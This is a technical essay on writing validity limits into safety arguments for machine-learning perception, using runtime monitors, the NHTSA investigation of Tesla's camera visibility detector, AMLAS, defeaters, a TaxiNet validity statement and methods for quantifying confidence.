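Take a vehicle whose safety argument limits the risk of harm to 0.01 per cent per trip, as long as its assumptions about operating conditions hold. Suppose that the conditions fail on 1 per cent of trips and the monitor catches 95 per cent of these cases. The share of trips that take place outside the argument without anyone noticing is then

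0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent.

This is five times the proved risk, but it measures exposure rather than harm. If more than one in five of these trips ends in harm, they add more than the proved 0.01 per cent to the total risk, but if only one in 100 does, they add little to it. The safety argument doesn't apply to these trips, so it can't limit the proportion that end in harm. Without other evidence, the only safe upper limit is 100 per cent.

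Both the cases that the monitor catches and its false alarms also carry some risk, because the vehicle relies on a fallback, such as stopping at the roadside or handing over to a driver. The table adds up these risks, assuming that the monitor raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of normal trips. The chances of harm in the last three rows are invented.

| Trip | Share of trips | Chance of harm | Contribution to risk |
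|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions hold, no alarm | 94.05% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Conditions hold, false alarm | 4.95% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Conditions fail, alarm | 0.95% | 1% | 0.010% |
| Conditions fail, no alarm | 0.05% | 50% | 0.025% |

The total is about 0.049 per cent, nearly five times the risk the engineers proved. Better proofs about the first row would barely change this total. The vehicle would also use its fallback on 5.9 per cent of trips, and five out of six alarms would be false. A more sensitive monitor would reduce the figure in the last row but increase the one in the second.

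The monitor would have to catch 99 per cent of the failures, or the conditions would have to fail on only 0.2 per cent of trips, to bring the undetected share down to 0.01 per cent. Showing a 99 per cent detection rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 independent test cases with no misses. These cases must also represent the failures that occur in operation, including ones nobody has thought of.

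The cases that a monitor misses may lead to harm more often than average. If the monitor and the network use the same camera, the monitor could miss the conditions in which the network is most wrong. Engineers therefore need to measure the harm rate among missed cases and can't assume it matches the rate among detected ones.

### Tesla's cameras in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to perceive the road. The driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added a degradation detection system that is supposed to recognise poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In a safety argument, this detector is a runtime monitor and the driver is the fallback.

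The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether the detector works well enough. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an upgrade means the agency has enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem. The upgrade is not a ruling that a defect exists.

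By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to examine six more that might be related. Its documents contain several kinds of statement that are easy to confuse:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The detector fails to recognise reduced visibility and to warn the driver appropriately | Alleged defect |
| In the crashes reviewed, it missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash | NHTSA's initial finding |
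| An updated detector may have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's analysis, according to NHTSA |
| The vehicles have a safety defect | Not established |

NHTSA is concerned about both the original detector and its update. From Tesla's responses, NHTSA also learned of further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the detector also missed the poor visibility in these crashes, perception and monitor failed together. The published documents don't show whether they failed for the same reason.

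In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of the evidence that a safety argument would need. For two versions of the detector, it requests the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. Tesla must also describe any reduced-visibility conditions that the system can't recognise, and state how much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility, the alert and the handover to the driver.

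In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks Tesla to explain both changes and provide any tests of their effect on drivers. It also asks whether reducing unnecessary braking made the system miss more real cases of poor visibility.

The letter also asks Tesla about operating conditions. NHTSA quotes public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. If the second statement were taken as an ODD, it would exclude nothing, and a safety argument would have to cover any fog and any sun angle.

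Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) described the investigation as still under way in October, and it appears to have led to no recall or formal defect finding so far. Land Line reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's investigation page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

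Investigators can't tell from the nine crashes how often the detector works, because the crashes exclude cases in which it warned the driver in time and the driver avoided a crash. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. To estimate a detection rate like the 95 per cent in the example above, investigators would need a sample of all drives in poor visibility, including the uneventful ones.

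## Writing the validity limits into the safety argument

Before a vehicle goes on the road, engineers can record much of what NHTSA asked Tesla for after the crashes, such as a list of conditions that the visibility detector can't recognise. If they write this information into the safety argument, next to the claims that depend on it, others can check later whether those claims still apply.

### Context, assumptions and assurance claim points

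Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions. A context box defines the scope of a claim, such as the network, camera and weather it covers. A separate box holds each assumption, for example that the test images are representative. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument is valid only where its context holds.

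An assumption box states a premise but doesn't justify it. According to *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), the inventors of GSN therefore proposed a separate confidence argument, which explains why each weak spot in the main argument deserves trust. Engineers mark where the confidence argument applies with assurance claim points (ACPs), which they can attach to a piece of evidence, a context box or the step from one claim to another.

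Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, put six such points on the argument for a learned component:

| Point | What needs its own argument | For the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| ACP1 | Assumptions about the operating conditions and the connections to other components | The aircraft taxis only in the listed conditions, and the camera delivers the kind of image the network expects |
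| ACP2 | The required performance is enough for system safety | Errors within the limit keep the aircraft on the taxiway |
| ACP3 | The training process and type of model | The chosen network can learn the task |
| ACP4 | The training data | They include aircraft near the edge |
| ACP5 | The test data | They can reveal the dangerous errors |
| ACP6 | The step from test results to the performance claim | The measured error rates also apply in operation |

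ACP2 concerns the premise that the system is safe if perception meets its requirement. ACP3 to ACP6 concern the premise that perception meets it.

Burton and colleagues write the step from tests to performance as an implication. If a network's score on a sample exceeds a threshold, then its probability of meeting its guarantee, for inputs that satisfy the assumptions, exceeds a target. The score alone doesn't justify this implication, so engineers also have to argue that the sample can reveal the relevant faults and represents the inputs, that the score correlates with real performance, and that the result extends to the whole domain even if some causes of failure are unknown.

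An experiment in the same paper shows how a test set can fall short. The researchers trained a small network to recognise pedestrians in street scenes, then masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. One feature map, a group of neurons that respond to a particular pattern, responded to the lower body in 84.6 per cent of cases when it was visible and in 5 per cent when it was masked, so the network had evidently learned to detect legs. A test set of partly hidden pedestrians would give an overall miss rate without revealing this, and if few of them had hidden legs, the weakness might go unnoticed. Because the experiment measured activity inside the network and not missed pedestrians, it gives a reason to doubt the test set (ACP5) but doesn't prove that the detector fails.

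### AMLAS

AMLAS is a method for building the safety argument while developers build the network. Each of its six stages has a GSN template for engineers to fill in:

1. Describe the system, its environment and the safety requirements on the component.
2. Translate these into requirements on the network's performance and robustness.
3. Set requirements for the data, collect the data and check them.
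4. Train the network and record the reasons for each design decision.
5. Verify the network on data that the developers have not used.
6. Check that it still meets its requirements inside the real system.

Paterson and colleagues apply AMLAS to a stop-sign detector. One requirement is that it correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. This could mean at least 95 per cent of each sign's frames, or 95 per cent of all frames taken together. Under the second reading, a detector could meet the requirement while missing one sign in 20 entirely. That reading allows the persistent errors that cause crashes, so whoever writes the requirement should specify which reading they intend.

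The data requirements need similar care if somebody wants to reuse the test results in a perception abstraction. AMLAS recommends that verification data contain more difficult cases than normal operation does, such as fog combined with low light. This helps find faults, but the resulting error rates don't describe normal operation. The example also requires equal numbers of each type of sign. That doesn't distort the rows of a confusion matrix, but the extra fog images raise the error rates in those rows.

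Researchers have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. Paterson and colleagues list several open questions, including how to justify the choice of data from a safety perspective and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid. Engineers can therefore use AMLAS to see where an argument about representative data belongs, but they still have to find the evidence for it.

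### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a trial in which the aircraft left the taxiway. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as finding that all the test images came from three videos.

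In their framework *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask engineers to search systematically for defeaters and document them, much as they already log hazards. People arguing that a system is safe tend to interpret evidence in its favour. One countermeasure is to write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe, and see how convincing it is.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is about the most advanced general-purpose AI models, adds a category called contextual doubt for factors outside the developer's control, including assumptions about the operating environment. Most doubts about a perception abstraction belong in this category, because developers can't control conditions such as sunlight and fog. The paper suggests monitoring during operation as one way to manage contextual doubts.

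*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each defeater that includes the reason for raising it, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact. A card for the taxiing aircraft might record that the error rates mix bright and dark images, so the model could greatly understate the risk in the dark. The most important reason to record is the one for dismissing a defeater. If the card shows that this defeater was dismissed because the aircraft taxis only in bright light, a later reviewer can see that the dismissal needs rechecking when the airline adds an evening flight.

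### A validity statement for a taxiing aircraft

A validity statement lists a model's limits in one place. The one below is for the heading-only model from the TaxiNet example, in which a controller turns the aircraft one heading bin at a time. The image counts are real, but the controller, the version labels and the monitor are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network and camera | TaxiNet build 1.0; camera type A on a fixed mount, 360 × 200 pixels |
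| Property | The aircraft never points more than 35 degrees away from the centre line |
| Time horizon | Four steps of the control loop |
| Starting state | Pointing straight ahead (the middle heading bin) |
| Environment conditions | The mixture of light and weather in the test images, about 43 per cent bright and 57 per cent dark |
| Data | 11,108 labelled test images: 7,035 straight, 2,101 left, 1,972 right |
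| Independence | Each image is an independent sample, and the error at each step depends only on the present heading |
| Unseen errors | No left-pointing aircraft reported as right in 2,101 images; the model allows up to 0.28 per cent |
| Result | The probability of turning too far is at most 13 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence |
| Monitor | Compares the reported heading with the compass and the charted direction of the taxiway, and measures image brightness; hands over to the pilot after two disagreements in a row or if the brightness leaves the tested range |
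| Events that withdraw the claim | A retrained network; a new camera or mount; changes to image processing, controller or step length; operation outside the tested conditions; error rates in operation outside the intervals used |

The plain error rates gave a probability of 10.0 per cent. The limit of 13 per cent is the worst case when each of the nine error probabilities is replaced with an interval, and the intervals are chosen so that all nine hold at once with 95 per cent confidence.

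The statement also has to say what supports each assumption:

| Assumption | Evidence so far | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The images represent operation | None from operation | Images from the planned routes and seasons |
| The images are independent | None; if they came in groups of ten near-identical frames, the limit would be roughly 20 per cent | A count of separate videos and days |
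| The error depends only on the present heading | Evidence against it: 91 per cent of bright images and 54 per cent of dark ones have the correct heading bin | Separate models for bright and dark |
| Each command turns the aircraft by exactly one bin | None; it is a simplification | Taxi trials with recorded commands |
| The true headings in the dataset are correct | None recorded | A comparison with surveyed positions |

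Filling in the third row shows that the statement can't yet apply to a real aircraft, because the light usually stays the same throughout a run. Engineers could write one statement for runs in bright light and another for runs in the dark, each with its own counts. This would be more useful than narrowing the interval around the mixed figure.

The same calculation could appear in a summary in two ways:

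| Overclaim | Claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "With 95 per cent confidence, TaxiNet keeps the aircraft's heading within limits in at least 87 per cent of runs." | "In a model with the error rates of TaxiNet build 1.0 on 11,108 test images, an aircraft that starts straight turns too far within four steps with a probability of at most 13 per cent. The confidence is 95 per cent if the images are independent. The model redraws the lighting at every step, so the result does not yet apply to a run in one kind of light." |

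The overclaim is arithmetically correct, but it presents a result about the model as a result about the aircraft. It also omits the time horizon, so a reader can't know that the model's estimate rises from 10 per cent for four steps to 28 per cent for ten.

### Retraining, new cameras and other changes

The error probabilities describe the camera and the network together. Retraining the network can change its estimate for the same picture, and a new camera can produce a different picture from the same position. After either change, the old counts describe a component that is no longer on the aircraft. The new component may well be better, but higher accuracy isn't enough to show this, because in the heading model, correcting 148 harmless errors slightly increased the risk.

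Not everything has to start again after a change:

| Change | Still usable | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Required behaviour, and test images that nobody used in the retraining | Run the new network on the images, then recompute the confusion matrix and the chain |
| New camera | Required behaviour | Collect new images in each state, then do the same |
| New controller | Confusion matrix, for the states that the tests covered | Derive the required behaviour again and recompute the chain |
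| New airport or season | Required behaviour, if the aircraft still moves in the same way | Compare the new error rates with the old intervals |

If developers repeatedly use the same test images to choose between retrained versions, they select partly for versions that happen to suit those images. The chosen version's measured error rate is then probably too low.

In stage 6 of AMLAS, engineers keep a deployment assumptions log of the hardware, sensors and software libraries that the argument relies on. The stage applies to the first deployment and every later update. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the network's weights with less precision. Paterson and colleagues treat this change as a possible cause of lost performance and repeat the verification on the vehicle's own hardware, even though nobody has retrained the network.

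Their example is less strict about cameras. It uses test images from a different camera than the one on the vehicle, on the grounds that the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. That may be a reasonable starting point, but two cameras with the same resolution can react differently to glare. Engineers could check for such differences by photographing the same scenes with both cameras and comparing the network's outputs, or by using the validation method of Peper and colleagues with the new camera as the new environment.

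Operation can also reveal that the original requirements were incomplete. Clinicians using a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis encountered a hazard that the designers had not listed. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue. According to Paterson and colleagues, the engineers returned to the hazard analysis as a result. A check on the network's error rates alone might have missed this problem.

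### What guidelines and standards ask for

Li and colleagues' survey of 104 papers ends with four recommendations for researchers who publish guarantees. All four apply to the validity statement above.

1. **Starting states.** Say whether the guarantee depends on where the system starts, describe the set of permitted starts, and show how the result changes with its size. In the heading model, the estimate for four steps is 10 per cent if the aircraft starts straight and 21 per cent if it starts pointing right.
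2. **Sensing and perception.** State the conditions on which the guarantee relies, such as limits on noise and delay or a minimum detection rate, and vary them. If TaxiNet reported a right-pointing aircraft as pointing left twice as often, the 10 per cent would become about 20.
3. **Neural networks.** Report measurable properties of the network, for example a limit on how much its output can change when the input changes slightly. Benchmarks should include versions in which only the network differs.
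4. **Uncertainty.** Name each source of randomness and give it its own limit. The recommended form is the nested one that Peper and colleagues use, with an inner probability for runs and an outer one for data collection. The statement above has this form, with limits of 13 per cent for the runs and 5 per cent for the data.

Li and colleagues expect these practices to make studies easier to compare and reproduce, but they have not tested this.

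ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard published in 2022, addresses some of the same problems. It deals with hazards that arise although no part is broken, such as when low sun exceeds what a camera can handle. Developers have to specify the intended function and its operating conditions, look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, and keep watching for unknown ones after release. Burton and colleagues use the same idea when they ask whether test results extend to triggering events that nobody has identified.

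ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements for the AI component and its datasets, an assurance argument, and measures during operation. UL 4600 calls for a safety case for an autonomous product with a defined operational design domain, and for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out what the agency asks of applicants. They should define an operational design domain for the learned component and show that the data are complete and representative of that domain. This guidance is not legally binding.

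### Whether to put a number on confidence

The 13 per cent in the validity statement depends on assumptions that the calculation does not test. Researchers disagree about whether engineers should also put a number on their trust in the whole argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) divides existing methods for assessing this trust into qualitative ones, which rely on expert judgement and defeaters, and quantitative ones.

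A simple mixed method counts defeaters. If engineers have found ten and resolved seven, they write 7|10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) warns against reading this as a probability of 0.7 and notes that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The count also doesn't show whether the three unresolved defeaters are trivial or include the lighting problem.

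*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calculates the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and estimates from data how often inputs fall in each cell during operation. It then samples inputs from each cell to find the share that the classifier gets wrong, and adds up these shares, weighted by those frequencies.

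In Dong and colleagues' first example, the inputs are points in a square with 62,500 cells. The estimated error probability is 0.489 per cent, with a 97.5 per cent upper limit of 0.490 per cent, but the network misclassified 1.8 per cent of the test points. Dong and colleagues assume that their data come from the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error estimates the same probability, and it is nearly four times the upper limit. Unless the test set was very small, one of the method's assumptions probably fails here. Dong and colleagues instead see the difference between the test error and their cell-by-cell error rates as a sign that the network is robust.

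One candidate is the treatment of empty cells. A cell without recorded data has no known correct label, so the method takes a vote among the network's answers in that cell. If the network is wrong almost everywhere in the cell, the wrong label wins and the errors count as correct answers. The method therefore assumes that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, which Dong and colleagues list as one of seven numbered assumptions. Another problem is that the upper limit of 0.490 fits their formula only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If the published figure were a variance, the limit would be about 0.88 per cent.

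The method may be more reliable for comparing networks, since some errors affect both networks equally. The researchers tried adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images to make a network more robust. It improved the estimated reliability of a detector for a simulated underwater vehicle. For a traffic-sign detector on a real ground robot, it reduced the mean average precision from 0.98 to 0.81 and, according to the estimates, may have made the detector less reliable.

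Subjective logic keeps the amount of evidence visible next to the result. After r successes and s failures, it assigns

belief = r / (r + s + 2) and uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2),

and the rest is disbelief. The expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty. That share depends on what the engineer assumed beforehand, and is one half if the engineer had no preference. Burton and Herd had already used subjective logic to formalise safety contracts when Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, applied it to separate operating situations. They tested an object detector on a driving dataset and counted how many people it found.

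| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure barely reflects the poor result in fog, because only 22 of the 24,650 people are in that row. The rate in fog is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8 to 45 per cent.

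CUBICS also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that every detection within a situation has the same probability of success. It also counts old results as much as new ones, so somebody would have to reset the counts after a retraining. The general method multiplies separate opinions about weather and time of day as if they were independent. Fog is often more common at dawn, and the product then gives foggy dawns too little weight. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of features. The six features in the AMLAS stop-sign example, such as rain and glare angle, have 1,728 combinations.

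*Defeater Cards* objects that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour. A number can also mislead without manipulation, and the fog data provide an example. Suppose the software wrongly labels 1 per cent of the clear daytime results as fog at dawn or dusk. By the formulas above, the expected detection rate in fog rises from 25 to 51 per cent, while the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. The uncertainty depends only on the number of results, so mislabelled results reduce it as much as correctly labelled ones. Herd and colleagues' formulas therefore suggest that mislabelling can cause overconfidence about a situation with so little data. They ran a similar test and concluded that it does not cause overconfidence and mainly makes the situations harder to tell apart.

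Supporters of numerical estimates have several replies. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* points out that confidence arguments in words can become very complex, and suggests that estimates may make them easier to analyse. Words such as "sufficient" can hide a doubtful premise, just as numbers can. A reader can recalculate the effect of mislabelled fog only because Herd and colleagues published their counts and formulas. Dong and colleagues include the four steps of their method in the safety argument as claims that need their own support. Herd and colleagues expect safety cases to combine calculations for some components with qualitative reasoning for the rest, and they do not want a single number for the whole system either.

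Quantitative methods also take work, and each judgement a user must enter as a number may add a weak premise. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) models how many of these judgements a method requires for an argument of a given size.

These replies justify using numbers based on counts, as long as the conditions are stated beside them. They are less convincing for premises that are not based on counts. Suppose an engineer is 80 per cent sure that the test images are representative and, if they are, 99 per cent sure of the error limit. The product is 79 per cent. Another engineer is 99 per cent sure that the images are representative but has so few that she is only 80 per cent sure of the limit, which also gives 79 per cent. More images of the same kind would help the second engineer but not the first, and readers who saw only the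 final figure could not tell which problem to fix.
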